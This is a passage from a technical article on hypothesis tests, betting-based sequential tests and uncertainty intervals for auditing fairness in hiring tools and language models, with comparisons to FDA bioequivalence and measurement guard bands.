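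Cherian and Candès used this method to find groups of COMPAS defendants whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average. A false positive is a person the tool labeled high-risk who did not reoffend. The audit flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among Black defendants the high rates were concentrated among the young. A comparison by race alone would have missed this age pattern. In a separate check on census data, at most 4.5% of flags were false on average, below the permitted 10%.

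Cherian and Candès mainly use "certification" for a finding that a system performs well enough for a group, while Tang and colleagues use the word for a finding that a violation exists. Cherian and Candès also consider false flags relatively harmless, but Tang and colleagues point out that wrongly declaring a violation can be expensive for a company. Both can be right, because one flag may only prompt an engineer to look at some data while another leads to a fine.

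To handle many groups, Tang and colleagues combined their tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and simulated audits of 26 groups averaging about 38 people each. When every group's disparity was exactly at the tolerance, the certification test falsely flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, compared with 90% for the most sensitive screening test. When every disparity was moderately above the tolerance, by a fifth of a standard deviation, the certification test found 12% of the violations and the screening test found 46%.

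### Checking repeatedly

Auditors can also accumulate false alarms by testing the same group many times. Suppose a regulator tests the hiring tool every week as new applications come in, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5%. An ordinary p-value is calculated as if the sample size did not depend on the results. Here it does, because the regulator stops once the data look bad, which can happen by chance.

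Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies in which there was no real difference between two groups and a researcher checked the data up to 100 times. Stopping at the first p-value below 5% produced a false positive in 37.6% of studies. That rate is lower than the 99% expected from 100 independent tests, because each check reuses the data from earlier ones. But it keeps rising with more checks and, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), approaches 100% if the sample can grow without limit.

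*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that readers may be unable to tell from the data alone that a researcher kept checking until a result became significant. They also need to know how the researcher decided when to stop. The same applies to a regulator who receives a finished audit from a company.

#### Betting against fairness

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that stays valid no matter how often the auditor looks. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the system is unfair. For the hiring tool, each bet could concern the next man and the next woman to apply. After each pair, the auditor's wealth changes as follows:

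new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result)]

A result is 1 if the tool selects the applicant and 0 otherwise. The stake, λ, is the fraction of the auditor's wealth at risk, and the auditor must choose it before seeing the pair. A positive stake is a bet that the tool favors men, and a negative one that it favors women. If λ is 0.16 and the tool selects only the man, the auditor's dollar becomes $1.16. If it selects only the woman, the dollar becomes $0.84. If it selects both or neither, the auditor still has $1.

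If the tool selects men and women at equal rates, these bets are fair, and the auditor can't make money on average, whatever the stakes. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis of equal rates when their wealth reaches 1/α dollars, where α is the acceptable false positive rate. If α is 5%, the threshold is $20.

A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, a result called Ville's inequality. If the chance were 10%, a gambler who always stopped at $20 would finish with at least $2 on average, which is impossible when the bets are fair. Because the 5% limit covers the entire game, the auditor can check the wealth after every pair and stop at any time.

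If the tool is unfair, the wealth tends to grow exponentially. With selection rates of 50% for men and 42% for women, the best constant stake is 0.16, and the auditor would typically need around 470 pairs to reach $20. A real auditor does not know the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it according to the results so far, which takes somewhat longer. Halving the gap between the selection rates makes the audit a little more than four times as long.

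Chugg and colleagues compared betting with a standard test that an auditor repeats on successive batches of data. They used datasets on credit defaults, census responses and health insurance. Without a correction for repetition, the standard test had far too many false positives, and in the few cases where it was faster than betting, its false positive rate was above 50%. With a correction, it was usually slower than betting. The researchers did not compare their method with other tests designed for repeated checks, so the experiments support using such tests but don't show that betting is better than the others.

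The method can also handle tolerances and comparisons among several groups. To allow for a tolerance, the auditor plays two games at once, one betting that the tool favors men by more than the permitted gap and the other that it favors women by more than that. Each game starts with a dollar, and the auditor rejects the null hypothesis if either reaches 2/α, or $40. If the true gap is 8 points and the rule permits 5, only the 3 extra points help the auditor, so the audit may need roughly seven times as many applicants as a test of exact equality. To compare four groups, the auditor can play three games and reject if any reaches $60.

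A company may also retrain its tool during the audit. The 5% guarantee still holds, provided the null hypothesis is that the tool treats the groups equally at every point in time. When Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, the betting test still detected the change, but it took longer than if the model had been unfair from the start.

If the data run out before the auditor's wealth reaches $20, the method lets the auditor draw one random number between 0 and 20 and reject if the wealth is at least that high. This optional step is mathematically valid and adds some power, but it may be harder to defend to people who aren't statisticians, because a company could reasonably object to failing an audit because of a random number.

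#### Passing, failing and running out of data

A larger limitation is that the betting test can fail a system but cannot pass it. If the system is fair, the audit continues until the auditor gives up. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a test that can do both. After each query, the auditor compares how well the data fit a disparity above the tolerance with how well they fit one within it. The auditor fails the system if the evidence for a violation is strong enough, passes it if the evidence for compliance is strong enough, and otherwise makes another query. If the budget of 4,000 queries runs out first, the result is inconclusive.

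They tested this on models that predict income, with a tolerance of 5 points. When the gap between men and women was about 17 points, the auditor needed around 200 queries on average. When the gap was about 9 points, the auditor needed around 2,400 on average, and 25% to 30% of the audits were inconclusive.

The test was inconclusive more often on another metric, the gap between men and women in how often the models correctly identified people with high incomes. For two models with gaps of around 8 points, 70% and 80% of the audits were inconclusive. An ordinary test using all the available data was right every time, but this was inevitable because the researchers had defined the right answer using the same 3,362 people.

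The test rarely gave a wrong verdict in these experiments, but each result is based on only 20 runs. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also do not claim exact error rates. They borrowed their stopping limits from a simpler kind of test, whose guarantees do not apply to theirs. An auditor who needs a guaranteed 5% false positive rate would be better off with betting, although betting can never pass a system.

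Betting can produce a range of plausible values as well as a decision, although Chugg and colleagues report only the decision. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) produces such a range for audits of mislabeled data. The auditor bets against every possible value of the quantity at once, with two games for each value, and discards a value once either game reaches 2/α. The remaining values form a confidence sequence, a range that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every check when α is 5%. The auditor of a hiring tool could use the same method to publish an updated range for the gap in selection rates every week, and stop once the range was narrow enough.

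## How does an audit work as an estimate with reported uncertainty?

An auditor can report a range of plausible values for a metric, with or without a verdict. For the hiring tool that selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the calculation uses the same logarithm and standard error as the test. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. The logarithm of 0.84 is about −0.17, and with 100 applicants in each group its standard error is 0.154, so the interval for the logarithm runs from about −0.48 to 0.13. Converting back to ratios gives an interval from 0.62 to 1.14.

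| Applicants in each group | 95% interval for the impact ratio | 95% interval for the difference in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 to 1.14 | −6 to 22 points |
| 2,000 | 0.79 to 0.90 | 5 to 11 points |
| 10,000 | 0.81 to 0.87 | 7 to 9 points |

An auditor who only compares 0.84 with 0.80 would write "pass" in all three cases, but the intervals differ greatly. With 100 applicants in each group, the tool might select women at anywhere from 62% to 114% of the men's rate, so the auditor does not know which sex it favors. With 2,000 in each group, the auditor has good evidence that it favors men. The true ratio could still be slightly below the threshold, but a ratio of 0.70 would be hard to reconcile with the data.

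With 10,000, the whole interval is above 0.80 but well below 1, and a reader would not learn the latter from the word "pass". For every 10,000 women who apply, the tool probably selects several hundred fewer than it would at the men's rate.

To halve the width of an interval, an auditor generally needs four times as many applicants. The interval for 10,000 applicants uses a hundred times as much data as the one for 100, but is only about ten times narrower.

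According to *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026), most methods that treat fairness metrics as estimates report the uncertainty but leave open whether to fix the system, monitor it, collect more data or do nothing.

The methods also measure different kinds of uncertainty, so two intervals for the same system can have different meanings.

| Kind of interval | What the auditor is uncertain about | Main assumption |
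|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | How far the sample differs from the wider population | The data are a random sample |
| Credible interval | The true value, given this sample | The statistical model and the prior are reasonable |
| Version-space interval | What the system would do with inputs the auditor has not tried | The auditor's candidate models include the real one |

None of these covers faults in the data, such as applicants whose sex the employer never recorded, although auditors can calculate separate bounds for missing information.

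### Confidence intervals

The intervals for the hiring tool treat the tool as fixed and account for the fact that different people might have applied. If a company regularly retrains its tool, the tool also varies, because different training data produce a different model.

*Fairness Uncertainty Quantification* (Roy and Mohapatra, 2023) gives the example of a college that retrains its admissions algorithm every year. Algorithm A has a gap of 4 points between men and women half of the time and 6 points the other half. Algorithm B has a gap of 4 points 95% of the time and 24 points the other 5%. Both average 5 points, but the college should prefer A because in a bad year B would be very unfair to a whole class of applicants. To estimate this variation, Roy and Mohapatra train many slightly altered copies of a model on the same stream of data and measure how much their gaps differ.

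Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, study the same problem with the bootstrap. Cherian and Candès resampled the data to audit a finished system, but Panero and colleagues also retrain the model each time. They draw a new dataset from the original one, train a model on part of it with a limit on how unfair the model may be, and measure the model's unfairness on the rest. Unfairness here is roughly the share of the model's predictive power that comes from race, sex and age.

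When researchers set a target level of unfairness, the unfairness of the resulting models varied around that target, and some models exceeded it. A developer who wants to be confident of meeting a threshold therefore has to aim for a stricter target. How much stricter depends on the data. The spread was wider for 5,855 defendants in the COMPAS data than for 20,800 law students in another dataset.

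An outside auditor usually cannot repeat this exercise, because it requires the training data and the ability to retrain the model. With black-box access, the auditor can estimate how fair the current tool is, but not how fair next year's version is likely to be.

Auditors should also check whether their 95% intervals contain the right value 95% of the time. Panero and colleagues tested several bootstrap methods on simulated data, where they could calculate the right answers, by computing 95% intervals for the effects of the sensitive attributes on a model's predictions. In linear regression, which predicts a quantity, the standard bootstrap's intervals contained the right value only 89% to 94% of the time, and a more elaborate version called the double bootstrap did better overall. In logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the standard version was accurate, but the double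 bootstrap's intervals contained the right value only 90% to 93% of the time. A third method gave intervals about 20 times too long. An auditor who reports an interval should therefore name the method and, ideally, test it on simulated data that resemble the real data.

### Credible intervals

Credible intervals are often easier to interpret than confidence intervals. If the auditor of the hiring tool has 100 applicants in each group and starts with a flat prior for each selection rate, the 95% credible interval for the impact ratio is again about 0.62 to 1.14. But the auditor can now say how likely the true ratio is to fall in a given range, which a confidence interval does not allow. If the model and prior are right, there is about a 37% chance that the ratio is below 0.80 and about an 87% chance that the tool favors men.

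The drawback is that the result depends on the prior, as it did for the two girls in the Adult dataset. A flat prior can even produce a gap that isn't in the data. If a lender's model approves all 5 creditworthy applicants in a small group and all 500 in a large one, the average estimate of the approval rate is 86% for the small group and 99.8% for the large one.

In *Uncertainty Matters*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024) extend this approach to metrics that depend on whether the system's decisions were correct. For each group, they count the people the system rightly accepts, rightly rejects, wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects. Like Ferrara and colleagues in their size-adaptive test, they combine the counts with a flat prior and draw many sets of underlying probabilities, but they then simulate new counts from each set before calculating the metric. The method works for any metric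 calculated from the four counts, or for several metrics at once, such as accuracy and fairness.

Because of this extra step, the result describes what another test of the same size might show. The range is about 40% wider than a credible interval for the true value, so auditors need to state which they are reporting.

Barrainkua and colleagues tested their method on German Credit, a small dataset of loan applicants, by comparing two ways of making a model fairer. Researchers often make such comparisons with ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into ten parts, train a model on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat this until they have tested on every part. The result can depend heavily on how they happen to divide the data.

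In 83% of 10,000 random divisions, one of the two approaches was clearly better on accuracy, fairness or both and not clearly worse on either. From a single typical division, the new method estimated this probability at 78% to 83%. Existing methods, which correct more crudely for the overlap between the ten training sets, estimated it at 64% to 68%. From the most misleading division, the new method estimated 51% to 56%, and the existing ones about 33%. The results are encouraging, but the main experiments use only one dataset.

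Cross-validation evaluates a way of training models, but an auditor usually wants to evaluate one finished system. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, points out that the same simulation works for a model that is already trained, even if it is a black box.

Panero and colleagues argue that confidence and credible intervals serve different purposes. A regulator who wants to know whether a company's procedure usually produces compliant models needs to know how fairness varies over repeated samples, while an analyst checking whether one particular model complies needs a credible interval. The distinction is useful but seems to fit their own methods best. The hiring tool's confidence interval also concerns one particular model, because the auditor never retrains it.

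### Version-space intervals

So far, the auditor's uncertainty has come from having data on only some people. An auditor with black-box access may instead have a complete list of the inputs that matter but only enough budget to submit a few of them, and so has to work out what the system would do with the rest.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, approach the estimate by ruling out models the company could be using. They assume the auditor knows who the applicants are and what type of model the company uses, but not which specific model of that type.

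Suppose a tool scores applicants from 1 to 100 and selects everyone at or above a secret cut-off. The auditor submits two applicants. The tool rejects the one with a score of 50 and selects the one with a score of 75, so the cut-off must be between 51 and 75. These 25 possibilities form the version space, the set of candidate models that agree with every answer the tool has given so far.

For each possible cut-off, the auditor can calculate the selection rates for all the men and women on the list. If the smallest gap among the 25 possibilities is 4 points and the largest is 9, the true gap must be between 4 and 9. The auditor can report the midpoint, 6.5 points, and be wrong by at most 2.5. If that is not precise enough, five more well-chosen queries are enough to find the exact cut-off. The interval is certain to contain the true gap if the auditor's assumptions are right, so it doesn't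 need a confidence level such as 95%.

#### Why the width limits later changes

The width of this interval also limits how much a company can change the gap after the audit. Yan and Zhang consider a company that passes an audit and then switches to another model. The auditor could repeat the old queries at any time, so the new model has to give the same answers to them. If the new model is of the same type as the old one, it is therefore also in the version space. Its gap must then also be between 4 and 9 points, so the switch can change the gap by at most 5 points. Yan and Zhang call an audit with this guarantee manipulation-proof.

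A confidence interval does not protect against a company changing its decisions after the audit. If an auditor submits a random half of the women on a list, the estimate of their selection rate may be very accurate. But a company with a flexible enough model could then change its decisions about the other half, moving the women's selection rate by up to 50 points in either direction.

However, the guarantee can require a very large number of queries. Yan and Zhang describe a case in which the model treats everyone in one group identically but could make any combination of decisions about the other group. A random sample of about two dozen people is enough to estimate the gap to within 25 points with 90% probability, however large that group is. But the auditor has to query more than half of the group to guarantee that the company cannot later move the gap outside that margin.

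#### When the model could be almost anything

The hiring tool with a secret cut-off was easy to audit because each answer revealed a lot about the others. Modern models are far more flexible. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a company's model could produce any combination of answers, no way of choosing queries protects against manipulation better than choosing them at random. In that case, the model's answer about one person provides no information about how it would treat anyone else.

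Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves the company. They count the decisions that the company could reverse to widen the gap, which are rejections in the favored group and selections in the other. If there are N such decisions, the auditor makes B queries and the larger group has s members, the company can widen the gap by at least:

(N − B) / s

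The hiring tool rejects 5,000 of 10,000 men and selects 4,200 of 10,000 women, so N is 9,200. Even if the auditor makes 1,000 queries and chooses them as well as possible, the company can still widen the gap by 8,200 / 10,000, or 82 points, from 8 points to 90, without changing the tool's answer to any query in the audit.

This is a worst case, since few employers would want a tool that makes such arbitrary decisions. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to ordinary logistic regression models and neural networks, it could not widen the gap as much as the formula allows. An auditor could also catch such a switch by making new queries after the tool goes into use. But an auditor who does not know what type of model a company uses should not present a narrow interval as protection against later changes.

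### How BAFA works

Yan and Zhang showed that finding the best queries is computationally intractable, so they designed a more practical algorithm. It repeatedly finds the two models in the version space with the largest and smallest gaps, and uses them to choose the next queries. The algorithm still requires the auditor to train many models of the same type as the company's, which is unrealistic for a large language model.

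Hartmann and colleagues adapted the idea for language models in BAFA, the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor. BAFA uses surrogates, which are smaller models that the auditor controls, to imitate the audited system's scores instead of copying the system itself. The surrogates are versions of BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters. The metric is the AUC gap, the difference between groups in how well the system ranks their inputs.

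The auditor starts with a pool of inputs and knows the right answer and the group for each. The audit then goes as follows:

1. The auditor submits a small seed set, with one input for each combination of group and right answer, and records the system's scores.
2. The auditor trains two surrogates. Both have to stay within 0.01 of the system's score on every input the auditor has submitted so far. Subject to that, one surrogate makes the AUC gap as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible.
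3. The two gaps are the ends of the interval, and the midpoint is the estimate. If half the width of the interval is no more than the error the auditor will accept, the audit stops.
4. Otherwise, the auditor looks for inputs on which the two surrogates disagree most, submits the top 16 to the system and returns to step 2.

For example, if one surrogate gives a comment a score of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2, the system's real score must differ from at least one of them. That surrogate has to change, which will often narrow the interval. The auditor learns less from submitting a comment on which the surrogates already agree.

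If the auditor always chose the most contested inputs, too many could come from one group, so BAFA gives extra weight to groups and answers that are underrepresented so far compared with the pool. A second version of BAFA also learns from earlier rounds which kinds of queries narrowed the interval most. The two versions performed similarly, and the results below are for the simpler one unless otherwise stated.

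### The two case studies

Hartmann and colleagues first audited a hate speech filter that they had deliberately made unfair by reversing some of the labels in its training data, more often for comments about Black people than for comments about white people. The audit used about 50,000 comments from CivilComments, a dataset of public comments on news sites. The true AUC gap was about 0.14.

The other audit used Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies. GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, read 50,000 biographies and scored how likely each person was to have various occupations. The researchers measured how well these scores separated professors from everyone else and compared the results for men and women. Nobody had made this system unfair on purpose, and the gap between men and women was only about 0.02 to 0.045.

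The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to fall below a target. Stratified sampling chooses inputs at random while keeping the groups in proportion. The middle column shows the results for BAFA's surrogates when the queries were chosen by stratified sampling.

| Dataset | Target error | BAFA | Surrogates with stratified queries | Stratified sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
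| CivilComments | 0.02 | 144 | 457 | 5,956 |
| CivilComments | 0.05 | 80 | 137 | 452 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.02 | 340 | 512 | 1,748 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.05 | 148 | 210 | 212 |

BAFA needed about 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling in the best case, but only about 1.4 times fewer in the worst. The gains were much smaller when the target was 0.05. The figure of 41 is also quite uncertain, because stratified sampling's 5,956 queries had a 95% interval of 1,268 to 7,652.

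The middle column suggests that at the stricter target, most of the reduction in the number of queries came from the surrogates rather than the choice of queries. On CivilComments, the surrogates alone reduced it by a factor of 13, and choosing the queries actively reduced it by another factor of three.

These savings do not contradict the theorem by Godinot and colleagues. The theorem covers a company that might change its model in any way it liked, while Hartmann and colleagues audited systems that stayed the same. A real language model tends to give similar scores to similar comments, so a surrogate can learn from a few hundred of those scores roughly how the model will score the rest.

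BAFA saves queries but not necessarily money. A typical run took four to six hours on a high-end graphics processor, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their aim of helping auditors with few resources. BAFA also requires the correct label for every input in the pool, so that the auditor can calculate each surrogate's AUC gap. With stratified sampling, the auditor only has to label the inputs sent to the system. If an audit starts without a labeled dataset, labeling 50,000 comments could easily cost more than a few thousand queries.

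### Would a real auditor know when to stop?

The query counts in the table rely on information a real auditor would not have. Hartmann and colleagues had the system's scores for the entire pool, so they knew the true gap and could calculate the error of each estimate. They recorded when the average error over 20 runs first fell below the target. A real auditor has only one run and cannot measure its error. The average also hovered around the target for a while, and after 250 queries on CivilComments it was still 0.020.

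A real auditor would instead have to use the width of the interval to decide when to stop, as in BAFA's stopping rule. But the experiments did not use this rule, so they do not show how many queries an auditor would make before stopping.

Other results in the paper suggest that this could be a serious problem. The surrogates are hard to train, and the auditor can never be sure of having found the largest and smallest possible gaps. When Hartmann and colleagues varied the amount of training, the interval widths changed dramatically. With one setting, the average width was still 0.183 at the end of the audit. Under the rule, an auditor who wants an error of 0.02 can stop only when the width is 0.04 or less, so many of these audits would not have stopped in time.

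In contrast, the second version of BAFA, which had slightly less training, ended with intervals only 0.009 wide on average, while its estimates were off by an average of 0.022. If the estimate is the midpoint of the interval, the true gap must have fallen outside the interval in at least some of these runs, and probably in most. The auditor would have stopped with an interval that was far too narrow.

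#### How often the intervals were right

Hartmann and colleagues also checked how often the interval contained the true gap. On CivilComments, it did in 95.4% of rounds, and in 99.9% for the second version of BAFA. On Bias in Bios, the figures were only 33.3% and 37.0%.

This is probably because the surrogates resembled the hate speech filter much more than GPT-4.1-mini. The filter was itself a variant of BERT, while GPT-4.1-mini is much larger and has a different design. The version-space guarantee assumes that the candidate models include the real one, and no version of BERT is likely to reproduce all of GPT-4.1-mini's scores. Most auditors of commercial language models will also lack a candidate that matches the real model.

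The paper describes the interval's width on Bias in Bios as a useful "proxy" for uncertainty, not a guarantee, partly because the true gap was only about 0.01 outside the interval on average. That average includes the rounds in which the interval contained the true gap. In the other rounds, the true gap was about 0.015 outside the interval, which is a lot for a gap of 0.02 to 0.045. The width also correlated less strongly with the error than it did on CivilComments, at about 0.4 compared with 0.7 to 0.9.

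An auditor who needs an interval with known coverage may do better with a random sample and an ordinary confidence interval, even if this takes more queries. The paper compares the errors of BAFA and stratified sampling but not their intervals, so it is unclear how much wider the confidence interval would be than BAFA's for the same number of queries.

#### How precise is an error of 0.02?

Whether an error of 0.02 is acceptable depends on the size of the gap. For the hate speech filter, an error of that size would put the gap between about 0.12 and 0.16, a clearly serious disparity. For GPT-4.1-mini, the estimate is 0.03, so an error of up to 0.02 means the gap could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05.

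The looser target of 0.05 is uninformative in this case, because an auditor who made no queries and reported no gap would already be within 0.05 of the truth. To learn much about a disparity this small, the auditor would need an error well below 0.02, but BAFA's average error was still 0.018 after 1,000 queries.

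## If an interval can be turned into a test, what is the difference?

An auditor can turn any confidence interval into a test, because both come from the same calculation. With 2,000 applicants in each group, the hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.84 and a 95% interval from 0.79 to 0.90. The auditor could also test each possible value of the true ratio at the 5% level, counting a sample ratio much higher or much lower than that value as evidence against it.

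| Possible true ratio | p-value | Does the test reject it? | Is it in the 95% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.001 | Yes | No |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | No | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.73 | No | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.046 | Yes | No (the interval ends at 0.899) |
| 1.00 | Below 0.001 | Yes | No |

The last two columns always give opposite answers. A 95% confidence interval contains exactly the values that a matching test at the 5% level would not reject, a relationship statisticians call duality. (The p-value for 0.80 is twice the 0.08 in the earlier test for compliance, because this test counts surprises in both directions.)

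A reader can use the interval to work out the verdict at any threshold, but can't work out the interval from knowing only that the tool passed at 0.80. If the audit also reports the ratio and an exact p-value, such as a ratio of 0.84 and a p-value of 0.16 against 0.80, a statistician can recover the standard error and then the whole interval.

### From a yes-or-no test to a bound

Privacy audits use the same relationship to turn a test into an estimate. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) audits machine learning systems that are claimed to provide differential privacy, a limit on how much any one person's data can affect a system's output. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The developer supplies a mathematical proof that ε is at most some value, and the auditor looks for evidence that it is at least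 some value. If the auditor's value is higher than the developer's, there is a mistake in the proof or the software.

The auditor flips a coin for each training example in a set to decide whether to include it, trains the system once, and then guesses from the result which examples were included. Each guess has at most a 73% chance of being right if ε is 1, and at most 88% if ε is 2.

Suppose the auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right. Under the strictest form of differential privacy, the chance of doing at least this well would be below 0.1% if ε were 1, at most 1.7% if it were 1.5 and at most about 34% if it were 2. The auditor can therefore reject 1 and 1.5 at the 5% level, but not 2. The largest value the auditor can reject is about 1.63, which is the lower bound on ε. Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with access to its internals during training and got a lower bound of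 1.8, compared with an upper bound of 4 from the proof.

A test gives a yes or no for one value of ε, while an estimator returns a number. Steinke and colleagues prove that an auditor can turn a test into an estimator by taking the largest value the test rejects as a lower bound on ε. The bound can be too high only if the test rejects the true value, which happens at most 5% of the time. The proof requires that data strong enough to reject some value of ε also reject every smaller value. Otherwise the test might reject 2 but not 1.5, and a bound of 2 would be wrong if the true value were 1.5.

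The same method gives a lower bound for the hiring tool's impact ratio. With 2,000 applicants in each group, the auditor can reject every true ratio up to 0.794 at the 5% level. A single test at 0.80 would tell the auditor only that the data did not prove compliance, while the bound also shows that the result was 0.006 below the threshold.

### Reaching a verdict from an interval

Hartmann and colleagues, for example, suggest declaring non-compliance only if the entire interval lies above the regulatory standard. Their metric is a gap, so higher is worse. For an impact ratio, where lower is worse, the entire interval would have to lie below 0.80.

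With a 95% confidence interval, this rule is a one-sided hypothesis test at the 2.5% level that presumes compliance. Suppose the true ratio is exactly 0.80, so the tool just complies. The interval will miss the true ratio in about 5% of samples, falling entirely below it in half of them and entirely above it in the other half. The auditor will therefore falsely accuse the tool about 2.5% of the time, and less often if the true ratio is higher. An auditor who wants the more usual 5% level can use a 90% interval.

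This weakens one of the paper's arguments for intervals. Hartmann and colleagues correctly object that a hypothesis test's conclusions are sensitive to the choice of threshold when auditors have few queries. But a verdict from their rule is just as sensitive, because it is the same test, and only the interval itself does not depend on the threshold.

A regulator could instead require the entire interval to be on the right side of the standard before declaring that a tool complies. This presumes non-compliance. Combining the two rules gives three possible outcomes:

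- **Compliant:** the entire interval is at or above 0.80.
- **Non-compliant:** the entire interval is below 0.80.
- **Inconclusive:** the interval has values on both sides of 0.80.

| Applicants in each group | 95% interval | Presuming compliance | Presuming non-compliance | Three-outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 to 1.14 | Pass | Fail | Inconclusive |
| 2,000 | 0.79 to 0.90 | Pass | Fail | Inconclusive |
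| 10,000 | 0.81 to 0.87 | Pass | Pass | Compliant |

An audit is inconclusive exactly when the two presumptions lead to different verdicts. Under the three-outcome rule, the regulator therefore doesn't have to choose a presumption until someone has to act on an inconclusive result.

The rule gives the wrong verdict at most about 2.5% of the time, whichever side of the threshold the true ratio is on, but it often gives no verdict. If the tool's true selection rates are 50% and 42%, the auditor will find it compliant in about 5% of audits with 100 applicants in each group, 29% with 2,000 and 89% with 10,000. If the true ratio is exactly 0.80, about 95% of audits will be inconclusive no matter how many people apply.

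### When the interval has no guarantee

These error rates hold only if the interval contains the true value as often as claimed. If a supposed 95% interval contains it only 90% of the time, the rule could produce false accusations in up to 10% of audits. An ordinary interval also loses its guarantee if an auditor recalculates it every week, so repeated audits need a confidence sequence.

The problem is worse for BAFA, whose interval for GPT-4.1-mini usually missed the true gap. Suppose a regulator allows a gap of 0.03, the true gap is 0.02 and BAFA's interval runs from 0.035 to 0.045. The auditor would declare a violation although the system complies. Nobody knows how often such errors would occur with another commercial model.

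Hartmann and colleagues recommend reporting "calibrated uncertainty", but these intervals were not calibrated. When the surrogates may not match the audited system, an auditor can use BAFA's interval to decide where to look next, but shouldn't use it to decide whether a company has broken a rule.

Credible intervals have a milder version of the problem. With an equal-tailed 95% credible interval, the auditor declares a violation when there is at least a 97.5% probability that the true ratio is below 0.80. This rule is sensible, but its rate of false accusations depends on the prior, especially for very small groups.

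### How drug regulators use intervals

Drug regulators already use intervals to make pass-fail decisions. To sell a generic drug in the United States, a company generally has to show that the body absorbs the generic and the original at similar rates and to similar extents. In a typical study, healthy volunteers take both products on separate occasions in random order, and researchers measure the drug's concentration in their blood. They then divide the generic's average by the original's, once for peak concentration and once for total exposure over time.

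The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *M13A Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024) recommends that the 90% confidence interval for each of these ratios lie within 80% to 125%. It notes that this is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, with the null hypothesis that the products are not equivalent. One test has to reject ratios of 80% or less, and the other ratios of 125% or more. The true ratio cannot be both too low and too high, so using two tests does not double the error rate.

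Suppose a study finds a ratio of 92% with an interval from 88% to 96%. The generic passes, even though the body clearly absorbs less of it. A generic with a ratio of 95% and an interval from 78% to 116% would fail, despite having an estimate closer to 100%. The FDA treats an inconclusive study as a failure, which gives companies a reason to recruit enough volunteers.

An interval used as a test still has a sharp line between passing and failing. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) tells companies to round the ends of the interval to two decimal places, so a lower end of 80.00% passes and one of 79.99% fails. By the same rule, the hiring tool would fail with 2,000 applicants in each group, because its 90% interval starts at 79.4%.

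The limits of 80% and 125% also came from outside statistics. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), a draft that the agency finalized in May 2026, attributes them to a clinical judgment about which products to keep off the market. The draft warns that when an outcome is simply success or failure, statisticians may disagree about the best test, and the one they choose may not correspond to an interval. Selection by a hiring tool is this kind of outcome, so a rule for audits should name the exact method.

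### Guard bands in measurement

Inspectors face a similar problem when they check whether a grocery scale is accurate or whether waste water contains too much mercury. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reproduces JCGM 106, an international guide to such decisions. (OIML is the International Organization of Legal Metrology, which works to harmonize countries' rules on measurement.)

The simplest rule in the guide is to accept any item whose measured value is within the limit. If the value is very close to the limit, the decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong. To reduce the risk of accepting bad items, an inspector can require the measured value to be inside the limit by a margin, called a guard band. With a guard band of twice the standard uncertainty (the counterpart of the standard error), an accepted item has at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the requirement, assuming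 a normal curve.

A guard band can also protect people from false accusations. The guide gives the example of a police radar with an uncertainty of 2% on a road with a speed limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only if the radar measures about 107 km/h or more.

The three-outcome rule for the hiring tool amounts to a guard band of 1.96 standard errors on each side of 0.80. If the tool selects half of the men, the limits are as follows:

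| Applicants in each group | Non-compliant if the sample ratio is below | Compliant if the sample ratio is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| 2,000 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

With 100 applicants in each group, the tool has to favor women slightly to count as compliant.

The guide's 2.3% is the chance that a particular accepted item is bad, because OIML defines its intervals by the probability that they contain the true value given the available information, as with a credible interval. The test's 2.5% is close to that figure, but it is how often the auditor's method goes wrong.

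The guide also describes a compromise that could suit regulators who want to keep a simple comparison with 0.80. In some checks of measuring instruments, inspectors compare the measured error directly with the permitted error, but only if the margin of uncertainty (twice the standard uncertainty) is at most a third of the permitted error. A regulator could likewise accept a direct comparison only from audits whose intervals are narrow enough.

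These precedents show that regulators can base binding decisions on intervals, but both rely on better data than many audits have. Drug researchers assign the order of treatments at random, and OIML's guide assumes that the inspector has corrected for all recognized systematic errors. If an employer's records are incomplete, a guard band based only on sampling error may be too narrow.

### What an interval adds to a verdict

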